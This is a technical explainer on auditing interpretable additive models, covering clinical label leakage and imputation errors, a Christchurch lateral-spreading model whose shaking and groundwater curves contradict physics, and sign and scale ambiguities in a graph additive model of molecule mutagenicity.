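The direction of a jump can count against the treatment explanation. If doctors started an effective treatment when systolic blood pressure fell below 80, patients just below that pressure should do better than patients just above it. In the pneumonia data, risk instead rises abruptly below 80. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors followed a threshold, but the simple model of treatment described above produces such a rise only if treatment begins too early and does harm. The body may start to fail near this pressure, or the step may be partly noise.

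The creatinine and sodium findings are more convincing because recorded treatment changes at about the same levels as the risk, but they could have other explanations. Patients with very high creatinine may often be people with long-standing kidney disease who receive regular dialysis and came to hospital for something else. They could survive more often than patients whose kidneys had just failed, even if no doctor followed a threshold. Prospective studies would be needed to show that the thresholds caused the deaths, as Lengerich and colleagues say.

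*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems in the field, suggests modelling the jump in pneumonia deaths near retirement age as a smooth curve plus a separate step. An analyst could do the same at any suspect value to estimate the size of the step. Caruana recommends comparing curves from other years and datasets. A jump caused by noise should move or vanish, while one caused by a rule should stay at the same value as long as doctors follow the rule. The three MIMIC versions all come from one hospital, so comparing them can't show whether a jump occurs at other hospitals.

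### Labels calculated from the inputs

To train a model that recognises a disease, researchers need to know which patients had it. Asking doctors to review every record is slow, so researchers often apply a published definition automatically. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect or confirm an infection and the patient's organs are failing. Organ failure usually means at least 2 points on SOFA, which scores six organ systems from measurements such as creatinine and bilirubin. If the model's inputs include these measurements, it can predict the label perfectly by relearning the definition.

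Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, call these inputs defining features. They cite a review of 22 sepsis prediction studies, 21 of which took their labels from such definitions. A standard accuracy test can't reveal the problem, because the test labels come from the same formula.

A model's learned curves can reveal that an input leaks the label. The liver part of the SOFA score depends only on bilirubin. It gives 0 points up to 1.2 mg/dL, 1 up to 1.9, 2 up to 5.9, 3 up to 11.9 and 4 above that. Hagmann and colleagues trained additive models to predict this score from the records of 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim, Germany. Without bilirubin, the model used all four of its other inputs: two liver enzymes, a measure of blood clotting and the platelet count. With bilirubin included, the curves for those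 four inputs were flat at zero, and the bilirubin curve was a staircase with steps at the score's thresholds.

The other curves go flat because bilirubin leaves no errors for them to explain. A merely strong predictor would leave some, and the other curves would keep part of their shape. The test that Hagmann and colleagues propose uses this difference and has two steps:

1. Train additive models on different combinations of candidate inputs and find the one that fits best. If several fit equally well, choose the simplest. The fit must be nearly perfect.
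2. Add the remaining candidates and check that their curves are flat.

They measure fit by the share of the variation in the labels that the model explains. For a numerical label with normally distributed errors, this is

$$D^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - \mu_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_n$ is the label of record $n$, $\mu_n$ is the model's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average label. A model that always predicts the average scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

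| Label | Inputs the test identified | Fit without them | Fit with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney score | Creatinine and 24-hour urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

The kidney score is the higher of two scores, one based on creatinine and the other on urine output. A sum of separate curves can't reproduce this exactly, so the fit stops at 95%. Adding a heat map for the two inputs could account for most of the remaining 5%.

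The sepsis model's curve for the SOFA score could mislead a reader, because it went flat even though the score is half of the definition of sepsis. Of the 28,122 observations with a suspected infection, only 522 had a SOFA score below 2, so knowing about the infection was nearly enough to know the label. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that an input played no part in the definition. The definition also identifies suspected infection from what doctors did, using the first dose of antibiotics and the first blood culture, so the model was largely detecting that doctors already suspected an infection.

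The test also works on models too complex to plot in full. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network on all 43 inputs to predict the liver score, then fitted additive models to the network's predictions instead of the true labels. An additive model that included bilirubin reproduced 99% of the variation in those predictions, and its bilirubin curve again resembled the score's definition. The network was 97% accurate on test data. When the researchers hid bilirubin by setting it to its average, the network predicted a score of 0 almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about what it would get by always guessing 0.

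The mathematical argument behind the test assumes that an additive model can approximate the labelling formula and that there are enough data for the curves to converge. The search also begins with inputs that correlate strongly with the label, so it could miss one that helps define the label but correlates weakly with it. A perfect fit on one input, with flat curves for the others, doesn't prove that somebody used that input to calculate the label, because an input that records the diagnosis would look the same. Someone has to read the label's definition to tell the two apart.

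Researchers continue to find leaked labels. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a systematic review, also ran an experiment. Every model reached an accuracy of 98.75% to 100% when the inputs included measurements that define the disease, however accurate it had been without them.

One solution is to keep the measurements that determine the label out of the inputs. Hagmann and colleagues also suggest predicting the future values of those measurements and then applying the label's definition to the predictions. Moving the label a few hours into the future may not help on its own, because today's bilirubin predicts tomorrow's well. If tomorrow's value is missing and analysts fill it in with today's, the two are identical.

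### Faults that leave a plausible curve

Imputation methods more sophisticated than filling in the average can make the resulting error harder to see in the curve. Chen and colleagues filled the gaps in MIMIC-II with MissForest, which predicts each missing value from the patient's other inputs, and with a method that averages the values of the most similar patients. They believed the true P/F ratios of the unmeasured patients were mostly near 1,000, but both methods filled in lower values, spread between 0 and 800. This made the curve too low over a wide range, rather than producing one conspicuous dip, so the model understated the risk of many patients with poor lung function.

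To expose this, Chen and colleagues add a large constant to every imputed value before training, so that imputed and recorded values don't overlap. The model then learns a separate curve for each group, and the researchers plot both on the original axis. For the P/F ratio, the curve for imputed values was far below the one for recorded values. This check requires a record of which values are imputed, which a finished dataset may not include.

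Information from the future can also produce a plausible curve. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes an audit of a model that uses data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death. The researchers found that an earlier version had also used each patient's total length of stay, which is unknown until the stay ends. Longer stays went with more deaths, so an additive model would probably have learned a rising curve, which a doctor could easily have accepted because sicker patients stay longer. The researchers removed the input and replaced all their earlier results.

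Such inputs can greatly affect accuracy. *LeakBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of leak, cites an earlier 2026 result in which adding leaking inputs to those consistent with what a hospital knows at admission raised the AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444. The AUPRC is a score that is higher when a model ranks rare outcomes near the top.

Some leaks are obvious from the input's name, such as an order for comfort care, which doctors give when they no longer expect a patient to recover. But *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) warns that laboratory results from a patient's last hours can also give away the outcome, and their curves would look like ordinary signs of severe illness. Its main safeguard for intensive-care patients is to test the model using only the first 48 hours of records. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records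 data extraction and preparation* (2025) suggests also expanding the outcome to include a move to palliative care as well as death, so that the model gets no credit for predicting a death after doctors and family have decided to withdraw care.

Timestamps can't settle every case. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) gives the example of an unplanned test for lactate, a substance that rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Doctors may order the test because they already suspect a patient is getting worse. A curve that rises with the number of tests would be accurate and use only information available at the time, but the model's prediction might simply reflect the doctors' suspicion. The paper recommends tracing where each input comes from and measuring how well the model predicts before the first recorded sign that doctors had recognised the illness. Doctors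 may have been worried before they wrote anything down, so the paper also recommends repeating this measurement with different signs of recognition.

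## An earthquake model that contradicted soil physics

If nothing else about a site changes, stronger shaking can't make the ground safer. Hsiao and colleagues found that their EBM of earthquake damage broke this rule and a similar one about groundwater. These errors are harder to explain as real effects than the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, which doctors could attribute to treatment. The researchers rewrote part of the model by hand to agree with physics, which made it less accurate.

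### How the ground spreads

Below the water table, water fills the gaps between grains of soil. Earthquake shaking raises the pressure of this water until the soil loses its strength and briefly behaves like a dense liquid, as Hsiao, Rathje and Kumar explain in *Investigating the Effect of CPT in Lateral Spreading Prediction Using Explainable AI* (2025). If the ground slopes gently or ends at a riverbank, the liquefied soil slides downhill or towards the river and carries the surface with it. Engineers call this lateral spreading. It can move large blocks of soil by a few centimetres to several metres, according to *Evaluation of liquefaction-induced lateral displacement using Bayesian belief networks*, and it damages foundations and buried pipes.

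Other things being equal, shallow groundwater, stronger shaking and a nearby river should each raise the risk. Shallow groundwater means a thicker layer of soil is saturated and able to liquefy, stronger shaking builds up more water pressure, and a river gives the soil an open side to move towards. But clay resists liquefaction, so a clay site with shallow groundwater may not move under shaking that would move a sandy one.

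### What the 15 plots showed

The data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. Researchers used remote-sensing images to measure how far the surface had moved sideways at each site. They counted movement of more than 0.3 m as lateral spreading, because they couldn't reliably distinguish smaller movements from none with this method. By this definition, 3,055 sites had spread and 4,236 had not.

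The model has five inputs: groundwater depth, elevation, slope, distance to the nearest river, and peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of the shaking as a fraction of gravity (g). It has 15 terms, with a curve for each input and a heat map for each of the ten pairs of inputs. The EBM was 80% accurate on test sites, compared with 84% for boosted trees and 82% for a random forest. Always predicting "no spreading" would be right for about 58% of the sites.

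The groundwater curve generally falls as the water gets deeper, as it should. But it is negative where the water is less than 0.7 m down, so the model treats very shallow groundwater as protective. The shaking curve is mostly negative below 0.42 g, positive between 0.42 and 0.51 g, and strongly negative above that, so the model also treats the most violent shaking as protective.

The heat map for these two inputs contributes -0.7 where shaking is above 0.51 g and groundwater is shallower than 1.2 m. The shaking curve is already strongly negative here, so the heat map makes the problem worse. A negative value in a heat map isn't always a fault, because in other cases it may only correct the total of the two curves.

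Hsiao and colleagues then counted the training sites in the two regions where the model made these errors. Only 21 sites had groundwater shallower than 0.7 m, and 2 of them had spread. The faulty corner of the heat map contained 35 sites, and 2 of those had spread. At the overall rate of 42%, we would expect about 9 of the 21 and 15 of the 35 to have spread. Chance would rarely produce such low counts if the sites were independent, but neighbouring sites often share the same soil, so 21 sites may amount to only a few separate pieces of evidence.

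The model had therefore described its training data correctly. Hsiao and colleagues think something missing from the inputs, such as soil type, kept these sites stable. Without that information, the model may have used very shallow groundwater as a proxy for soil that doesn't liquefy.

### Was soil type the missing variable?

Two earlier studies by the same researchers tested the effect of including soil information in a model's inputs. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024), in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, trained boosted trees on 6,505 Christchurch sites. They examined the model with SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs, and found the same reversed effect of shaking. Of the training sites with shaking above 0.52 g, 83% had not spread.

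They then added four inputs that summarised the type and strength of the soil in the 4 m below the water table. The reversed effect remained, and accuracy on test sites fell from 84.2% to 82.8%. Dropping slope and the two measures of soil strength raised accuracy to 85.5%. The model had learned sensible relationships between soil and risk, for example that clay lowers the risk, but these didn't correct what it had learned about shaking.

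The summaries may have been too crude. In 2025, Hsiao and colleagues used a neural network to compress detailed soil profiles into 20 numbers per site. Engineers obtain these profiles by pushing an instrumented cone into the ground. Accuracy rose from 79% without soil data to 83% with the compressed profiles, or about 20 more correct predictions among 505 test sites. The most useful of the 20 numbers reflected whether the soil between 1 and 3 m down was sand or clay. Soil type therefore seems to matter, but Hsiao and colleagues don't discuss whether the effect of shaking was now in the right direction. Adding the soil data halved the dataset, because only 3,364 of the 6,704 sites had a matching profile.

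The 2024 study suggests other causes for the reversal. Many of the strongly shaken sites that did not move were on high ground far from the river. The model had elevation and distance from the river as inputs, so it could have used those instead of shaking to account for the lack of movement. But when inputs are this strongly correlated, a model can split the effect among them in several ways and still fit the data.

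Some of the labels may also be wrong. Among sites with shaking of 0.43 to 0.47 g, 77% of those more than 3 m above sea level were labelled as having spread, compared with 44% of those lower down. But field records, which relied on visible cracks, described the higher area as having minor liquefaction "with no apparent lateral movement". The EBM's shaking curve peaks near 0.46 g, so some of that peak may come from disputed labels.

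Learning about shaking from one earthquake is also difficult more generally, because each site has only one shaking value and nearby sites have similar values. A narrow range of shaking can therefore identify particular neighbourhoods, and the model can use it as a rough proxy for location. Elevation would narrow down the location further. This may be why the heat map for elevation and shaking was the most important term in the EBM, with an average absolute contribution of 0.78.

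### Rewriting six of the terms

Hsiao and colleagues edited the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance to the river, and the three heat maps that combine them. They didn't edit the curve for slope, because slope had little effect, or the one for elevation, because physics doesn't determine which way its effect should go.

They began by sampling 100 evenly spaced points along each curve and choosing by hand the ones that agreed with physics. For groundwater, they threw out the points below 0.7 m and those between 1.0 and 1.5 m. They then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the remaining points:

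$$f(x) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-a(x-b)}} + d$$

Here $b$ sets the position of the middle of the S, $a$ its steepness, $c$ its height and $d$ its starting level. A sigmoid either only rises or only falls, so it can't reproduce the faulty dips. It also flattens at both ends, which limits the effect of extreme inputs.

The sigmoid was a poor fit for distance to the river. The learned curve peaks at 1.61 about 0.1 km from the river, drops sharply to 0.5 and then declines gradually to -0.36 at 0.49 km. Hsiao and colleagues drew a step by hand instead, reasoning that a riverbank is either close enough to give the soil an open side or too far away to matter.

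Each heat map is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. To build a replacement, the researchers added the two edited curves together at the centre of every cell, then rescaled the result to have the same lowest and highest values as the learned map. They didn't want to discard everything the model had learned about the pair, so they replaced a cell only if

$$\frac{|r - f|}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}} > 0.4$$

where $f$ is the cell's learned value, $r$ is its replacement, and $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values on the learned map. Suppose a map runs from -1 to +1. A cell with a learned value of -0.7 and a replacement of +0.6 differs by 65% of the range, so it changes. A cell with a learned value of +0.1 and the same replacement differs by 25% and stays as it is. (These numbers are invented.)

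For groundwater and shaking, the rule changed about 12% of the cells, including the faulty corner. The researchers had also tried dividing the difference by the cell's learned value. That version mostly changed cells with values close to zero, where a small difference is a large percentage, and it did not remove the fault.

A heat map is supposed to add only the joint effect of two features, but the replacement maps use the sum of two curves, which contains no joint effect. Wherever the researchers replaced a cell, the model in effect counts groundwater and shaking a second time. The rescaling also preserves the extremes of a map that the researchers had reason to distrust.

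The correction is also incomplete. The rule keeps many learned cells, and the edit does not change the heat maps that combine shaking with elevation and slope. In a SHAP plot of the edited model, the contribution of shaking rises with its strength, as it should. This is good evidence about the sites in the plot, but the model could still predict lower risk under stronger shaking for some other combination of inputs.

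Hsiao and colleagues were also concerned that the original model relied so heavily on elevation. They argue that the edit lessens this concern because the heat map for distance and shaking is now the most important term, at 0.81. But the heat map for elevation and shaking contributes as much as before, and it ranks lower only because an edited term has grown.

### The cost in accuracy

On the test sites, the edit reduced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. False positives, which are sites wrongly predicted to spread, rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of all test sites, or from about one in eight to more than one in five of the sites that did not spread. False negatives fell only slightly, from 13.2% to 12.8%, so the edited model detected almost no additional sites that did spread.

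The two models gave different predictions for 165 test sites. The original was right about 109 of them and the edited model about 56.

The paper doesn't mention recentring the edited terms or adjusting the constant, so the edit may have raised scores overall. If so, lowering the constant would be an easy way to remove some of the extra false alarms. It wouldn't restore the AUC, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change how the sites rank.

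One of the new false alarms was site 2639, which was 90 m from the river and had shaking of 0.52 g but did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because its heat map for distance and shaking contributed -3.7 to the log-odds of spreading. Physically, strong shaking close to a river should be dangerous. In the edited model, the same heat map contributes +3.2, and the prediction is wrong. This change multiplies the predicted odds of spreading by about 1,000.

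Hsiao and colleagues prefer the edited model's reasoning even here, and suspect that soil or some other missing factor kept the site stable. Physics supports a positive contribution, but not the specific value of +3.2, which depends on the extremes of the learned map.

### Is the trade acceptable?

Hsiao and colleagues describe a loss of 4 to 5 percentage points in accuracy as acceptable, but they don't say for what use. A model could reach 58% by always predicting "no spreading". The original model beat that figure by about 22 points and the edited model beats it by about 17, so the edit removed more than a fifth of the accuracy the model had gained from its inputs.

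This comparison favours the original model, because the test sites come from the same earthquake as the training sites. If the original learned an accidental link between shaking and soil in 2011, that link would also help it predict the test sites. Despite the drop in accuracy, the study therefore doesn't show whether the edited model would do better or worse than the original in another earthquake.

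There is a good argument for editing the model's shaking curve. The soil under Christchurch will be much the same in the next earthquake, but the strongest shaking may hit different neighbourhoods. A model that associates shaking above 0.51 g with safety could then predict low risk for the places in most danger. The argument for editing the groundwater curve is weaker if the model is used only in Christchurch. If very shallow groundwater there happens to coincide with stable soil, it may remain a useful proxy, though it could easily fail in another city.

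Researchers could test this on a different earthquake. The displacement measurements used for the labels come from a study of the whole Canterbury earthquake sequence, so suitable data may already exist for the same area. A simpler check would be to hold out entire neighbourhoods from the 2011 data, which would make it harder for a model to use shaking to identify a location.

Agreeing with accepted engineering knowledge doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. *Evaluation of the Lateral Displacement Index Framework for Regional-scale Liquefaction Hazard Assessment* tested a widely used engineering method on 1,683 soil soundings, paired with observations from the same earthquake. The method gave acceptable estimates of movement in only 27% of cases and had a false-positive rate of 45%. These figures aren't comparable with those for the EBM, because the method predicts how far the ground moves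 and the EBM predicts whether it spreads. But they suggest that the usual theory overestimated movement at many sites in Christchurch.

### Imposing the direction during training

An analyst can prevent the wrong trend during training instead of editing the finished model. For example, a monotone constraint restricts the trees so that the prediction never falls as shaking increases. Training can then adjust the other terms to the restriction, which can't happen after a manual edit.

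Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, tried this on the same 7,291 sites, without elevation as an input. The accuracy cost was higher than for the manual edit:

| Model | Correction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, five inputs | Manual edit of six terms | 79.9% | 75.0% |
| EBM, four inputs | Constraint on shaking | 80.1% | 70.5% |
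| EBM, four inputs | Constraints on all inputs | 80.1% | 67.2% |
| Boosted trees, four inputs | Constraints on shaking, groundwater and distance | 82.5% | 69.3% |

The manual edit may appear to reduce performance less partly because it corrected less. It left many of the learned heat-map cells unchanged, while the constraint on shaking applies to every term that uses shaking. The edited model also included elevation, which may have helped it. Kumar, who co-wrote the study of the manual edit, puts the performance loss at about 10 percentage points rather than 5. He cites an unfinished manuscript, so the figure may refer to an earlier version.

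Kumar also checked whether the models obeyed four rules for every combination of inputs within the range of the data. He used a solver, a program that either finds a combination that breaks a rule or proves that none exists. One rule was that stronger shaking should never lower the score. Another was that a model shouldn't predict spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 m. The other two covered weakly shaken sites more than 2.5 km from a river.

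The unconstrained EBM broke all four rules. With constraints on all its inputs, it broke only the groundwater rule, and narrowly: it gave a 50.3% chance of spreading for a site 3 m from a river with groundwater 5.003 m down. The constraint prevents deeper groundwater from raising the score, but the score can still be too high at a given depth. A reviewer could approve every plotted curve and miss this violation, because it appears only when the contributions are added up. Kumar chose the 5 m limit for Christchurch, and narrowly failing to meet it matters less than getting the effect of shaking backwards.

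Constraints can also hide a problem. In the GitHub discussion *Monotone models*, the EBM software's developers report that when a constraint imposed during training blocks an effect, the effect tends to shift to correlated inputs. If the shaking curve can't lower the predicted risk in a stable neighbourhood, for example, the elevation curve might lower it instead. The shaking curve would then look correct, and a reader would have no clear physical reason to object to the elevation curve.

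The developers suggest correcting the finished curve with isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. A curve with heights of 1, 3, 2 and 4 becomes 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. InterpretML's documentation page *Interpretable Classification* shows a single command that prevents a finished curve from falling.

Isotonic regression gives the analyst fewer choices than selecting trustworthy points by hand, and it can produce a quite different curve. On the Christchurch shaking curve, it would average the peak with the strongly negative stretch after it, pulling the peak down to a level top. The manual method discarded the points that contradicted physics and fitted a rising curve through the rest. The heat maps need separate treatment with either method.

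### When a constraint costs nothing

Making a model physically or medically consistent doesn't always reduce its accuracy. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used boosted trees with 23 inputs and records of 85,432 patients to predict whether prostate cancer patients would survive for ten years after treatment. Partial dependence plots showed predicted survival rising and falling erratically as tumour stage increased, even though a later stage should never improve a patient's chances.

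Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians about the direction of each effect. After discussing the answers with a clinical colleague, they constrained nine inputs, including age, tumour stage and other illnesses, so that higher values could never raise predicted survival. The AUC was 0.77 with and without the constraints. When they trained on only 100 or 200 patients, the constrained model did better, probably because the clinicians' knowledge made up for the lack of data.

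*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025), a benchmark of credit-risk models, defines the price of monotonicity as the relative change in a performance measure when an analyst adds monotonicity constraints. In the prostate study, AUC barely changed. For the Christchurch EBM, accuracy fell by about 12% in relative terms with a constraint on shaking.

One likely reason for the difference is that the bumps in the prostate model were mostly noise, or that its many other inputs could replace any information the bumps carried. In Christchurch, the reversed effect of shaking carried a lot of information about which sites had spread, and the three other inputs couldn't replace it. If adding a constraint lowers accuracy this much, an analyst has reason to look for a missing variable or faulty labels, since smoothing away noise should barely affect accuracy.

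## A molecule model with a learned distance weighting

The shaking curve in the earthquake model clearly fell above 0.51 g, and only what to do about it was open to dispute. Other additive models are harder to read. If a model multiplies each contribution by a learned weighting, the height of a bar has no fixed meaning, and even its sign can depend on how training happened to split the product between the two. The graph neural additive network (GNAN) of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues is one such model. They suggest checking its plots against established science, and their example is a model that predicts which molecules are mutagenic, meaning that they change DNA.

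### How the model scores a molecule

Each atom is a point in the molecule's graph and has 14 yes-or-no inputs, one for each chemical element in the data. Exactly one of them is a yes. A shape function $f_k$ turns input $k$ into a number, so atom $j$ has the value

$$v_j = \sum_k f_k(x_{jk})$$

where $x_{jk}$ is 1 if the atom belongs to element $k$ and 0 if not. A second learned function, $\rho$ (rho), weights these values by distance, which is the number of bonds on the shortest path between two atoms. Every atom $i$ collects a weighted sum from the whole molecule, including itself:

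$$h_i = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_i(\ell_{ij})}\ \rho\left(\frac{1}{1+\ell_{ij}}\right) v_j$$

Here $\ell_{ij}$ is the distance between atoms $i$ and $j$, and $n_i(\ell_{ij})$ is the number of atoms at that distance from atom $i$. Dividing by this number makes three neighbours share the weight a single neighbour would get. The input to $\rho$ is 1 for the atom itself, 1/2 for a neighbour and 0 for an atom that no path reaches. The log-odds score is the sum of $h_i$ over all atoms.

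Hydrogen cyanide is a chain of three atoms, H–C–N. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $\rho$ gives a weight of 1 to the atom itself, 0.5 at one bond away and 0.2 at two bonds away, and that the atoms' values are -0.2 for hydrogen, 0.2 for carbon and 0.4 for nitrogen. Hydrogen's total is -0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = -0.02. Carbon has two neighbours, which share the weight of 0.5, so its total is 0.2 + 0.25 × (-0.2) + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25. Nitrogen's total is 0.46. The three totals add up to a score of 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% probability of being mutagenic.

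The same score can also be split by where the information came from:

| Atom | Weight in H's sum | Weight in C's sum | Weight in N's sum | Total weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.45 | -0.2 | -0.29 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| N | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.4 | 0.58 |

Carbon has the largest total weight only because it sits in the middle.

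### What the published plots show

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained the model on Mutagenicity, a public dataset of 4,337 molecules. According to Homberg's *The Mutagenicity Dataset*, 2,401 of them are mutagens. The whole model fits in one figure, with a curve for $\rho$, a bar for each element and a constant of -5.6672. The curve shows that distant atoms matter less. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues read the bars as showing that calcium, sodium and lithium make a molecule more likely to be mutagenic, while nitrogen and phosphorus are slightly protective.

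A second figure is a heat map of each bar's value multiplied by $\rho$ at each distance. Positive cells push the prediction towards mutagenic. The cells for a calcium atom itself and for an atom one bond away from calcium are positive.

The model was 72.2% accurate, compared with 64.1% to 73.1% for six black-box graph networks. Always guessing "mutagenic" would be right about 55% of the time.

In a hypothetical example, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest that scientists who already knew that calcium lowers mutagenicity could spot the conflict in the plots and correct the model. The paper doesn't claim that calcium has this effect or report that anyone edited the bar or tested a corrected model.

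### Signs that can flip

Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, point out that the two parts of a GNAN have no fixed scale. For any number $\gamma$ other than zero,

$$\rho \cdot f = \left(\frac{\rho}{\gamma}\right) \cdot (\gamma f)$$

With $\gamma = -1$, every bar changes sign and the $\rho$ curve turns upside down, but no prediction changes. The constant is part of $f$, so it changes sign too. The published constant of -5.6672 could equally be +5.6672, or -56.672 with a $\rho$ curve a tenth as high.

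A reader therefore has to take signs from the product of the two plots, which the heat map shows. The weighting can also be negative over only part of its range. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained another GNAN to sort 19,717 papers on diabetes into three classes, using the words in each paper and the citations between papers. For two of the classes, the weighting became negative for papers many citations apart. A word that counted towards one of these classes when it appeared in the paper being classified would count against that class when it appeared in a distant paper.

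The missing scale also affects error bands. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues drew a 95% band around $\rho$ by refitting the Mutagenicity model to 200 resampled datasets. If one refit produces a curve twice as high with bars half as tall, the band gets wider even though the predictions are the same. The paper doesn't mention putting the refitted curves on a common scale. This could be done by dividing each curve by its value at distance zero and multiplying the bars and the constant by that value. Each bar would then give an element's contribution to its own atom's sum, apart from the constant.

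### Where zero falls on the bars

The heat map doesn't resolve a second ambiguity, which neither paper spells out but which follows from the GNAN equations. For an atom of element $t$, the value splits into a constant and a bar:

$$v_j = \underbrace{\sum_k f_k(0)}_{\text{constant } b} + \underbrace{f_t(1) - f_t(0)}_{\text{bar for element } t}$$

Every atom belongs to exactly one element, so it always gets the constant plus one bar. Raising all the bars by 1 and lowering the constant by 1 therefore changes no atom's value and no prediction. For a given scale, the model determines the differences between the bars and the sum of each bar and the constant, but not the height of any single bar. Correlated inputs in an ordinary table can produce a similar ambiguity, but here it is exact for any data.

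In the hydrogen cyanide example, the constant could be -0.5, with bars of 0.3 for hydrogen, 0.7 for carbon and 0.9 for nitrogen. All three elements would then seem to raise the risk. The constant could also be 0.3, with bars of -0.5, -0.1 and 0.1, and hydrogen and carbon would seem to lower the risk. Both versions give every molecule the same prediction. In the published model, moving the whole constant into the bars would make every bar shorter than 5.6672 negative. The heat map would also change, because it leaves out the constant.

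The constant also applies to every atom, although the paper calls it the bias term, which usually means a number added once. A reader who added -0.5 only once to the weighted bars for hydrogen cyanide would get a score of 2.64 and a probability of 93%, instead of 0.69 and 67%.

Correcting the molecule model by setting the calcium bar to zero would leave each calcium atom with a value of -5.6672, which a chemist probably wouldn't consider "no effect". Deleting a term from the pneumonia model was safe because that model's terms were centred.

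Centring the bars over all the atoms in the training data would make them easier to read, because each bar would then show how an element differs from the average atom.

### At most 29 molecules

The bars for calcium, sodium and lithium are probably based on very few examples. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) and *COMRECGC* (2025) both removed every molecule containing an element that occurs fewer than 50 times in the dataset. This left 4,308 of the 4,337 molecules and, according to *COMRECGC*, 10 of the 14 elements, so only 29 molecules contain any of the four rarest elements.

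Neither paper names the four rare elements. The dataset loader in kgcnn, a software library for graph networks, lists all 14 elements, and the only metals among them are sodium, potassium, lithium and calcium. The other ten, such as carbon, oxygen and chlorine, are common in organic molecules, so the four metals are very likely the rare ones. If so, at most 0.7% of the molecules contain calcium, sodium or lithium. As with the wet, strongly shaken cases in the earthquake model, a few unusual molecules could have determined what the model learned. Getting all 29 molecules wrong would lower the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

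Many of these atoms may also have no bonds. The kgcnn loader removes unconnected atoms but keeps the four metals, because they can occur as separate ions in a salt. If a calcium ion has no bonds, no atom is one bond away from it, and the heat-map cell for that distance corresponds to no pair of atoms in the molecule. The model instead uses the value of $\rho$ for atoms with no path between them.

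Even a small weight for unreachable atoms can have a large effect. In a molecule with 29 connected atoms and one ion, the ion is the only unreachable atom for each of the other 29, so it gets the full weight from each of them. If $\rho$ is 1 for the atom itself and 0.05 for unreachable atoms, the ion has a total weight of 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. More than half of that total comes from a weight that looks negligible on the plot.

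Manufacturers often turn a drug into a sodium salt to help it dissolve. Sodium in the record may therefore reflect how someone prepared the compound more than what the compound does to DNA, which would make it a shortcut feature. Weak evidence also suggests that sodium's effect isn't in the published direction. Homberg removed salts, duplicates and mixtures from the dataset by hand, which cut it from 4,337 entries to 4,247 and from 2,401 mutagens to 2,362. Of the 90 removed entries, 39 (43%) were mutagens, compared with 55% of the whole dataset. But the figures don't separate salts from duplicates and mixtures.

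### Does nitrogen protect against mutagenicity?

The nitrogen bar is based on far more data, and it shows nitrogen as slightly protective, which seems to contradict chemistry. Kazius, McGuire and Bursi published the dataset in 2005 in a study of toxicophores, groups of atoms that make a molecule toxic. Two well-known examples are the nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) and the amino group (one nitrogen and two hydrogens), when either is attached to a ring such as benzene. *NICE* (2026), a paper on explaining the predictions of graph networks, treats both groups as the correct explanation for mutagenicity in this dataset.

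The amino group is weaker evidence than it appears. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) cites Kazius and colleagues as saying that an amino group becomes fully mutagenic only after enzymes activate it, and that the dataset includes only tests without this step. The paper concludes that amino groups have little influence on the labels and that a nitro group on a benzene ring is the only group that separates the two classes. A chemist checking the model would need to know which laboratory test produced the labels, because the textbook rule may not apply to that test.

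The nitro group still needs explaining. The sign of the nitrogen bar may be meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary. To learn whether the model treats nitrogen as protective, a reader has to compare the nitrogen bar with those for carbon and hydrogen, which make up most of a typical organic molecule.

Another possibility is that the model attributes the nitro group's effect to oxygen. Nitrobenzene is a benzene ring with a nitro group, and aniline is the same ring with an amino group. Their graphs have the same shape, but nitrobenzene has two oxygens where aniline has two hydrogens. A GNAN therefore gives their nitrogen atoms exactly the same contribution, and any difference between the predictions has to come from the bars for oxygen and hydrogen. The model could correctly flag nitro compounds through a high oxygen bar while the nitrogen bar stayed low, but the same oxygen bar would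 also apply to harmless alcohols.

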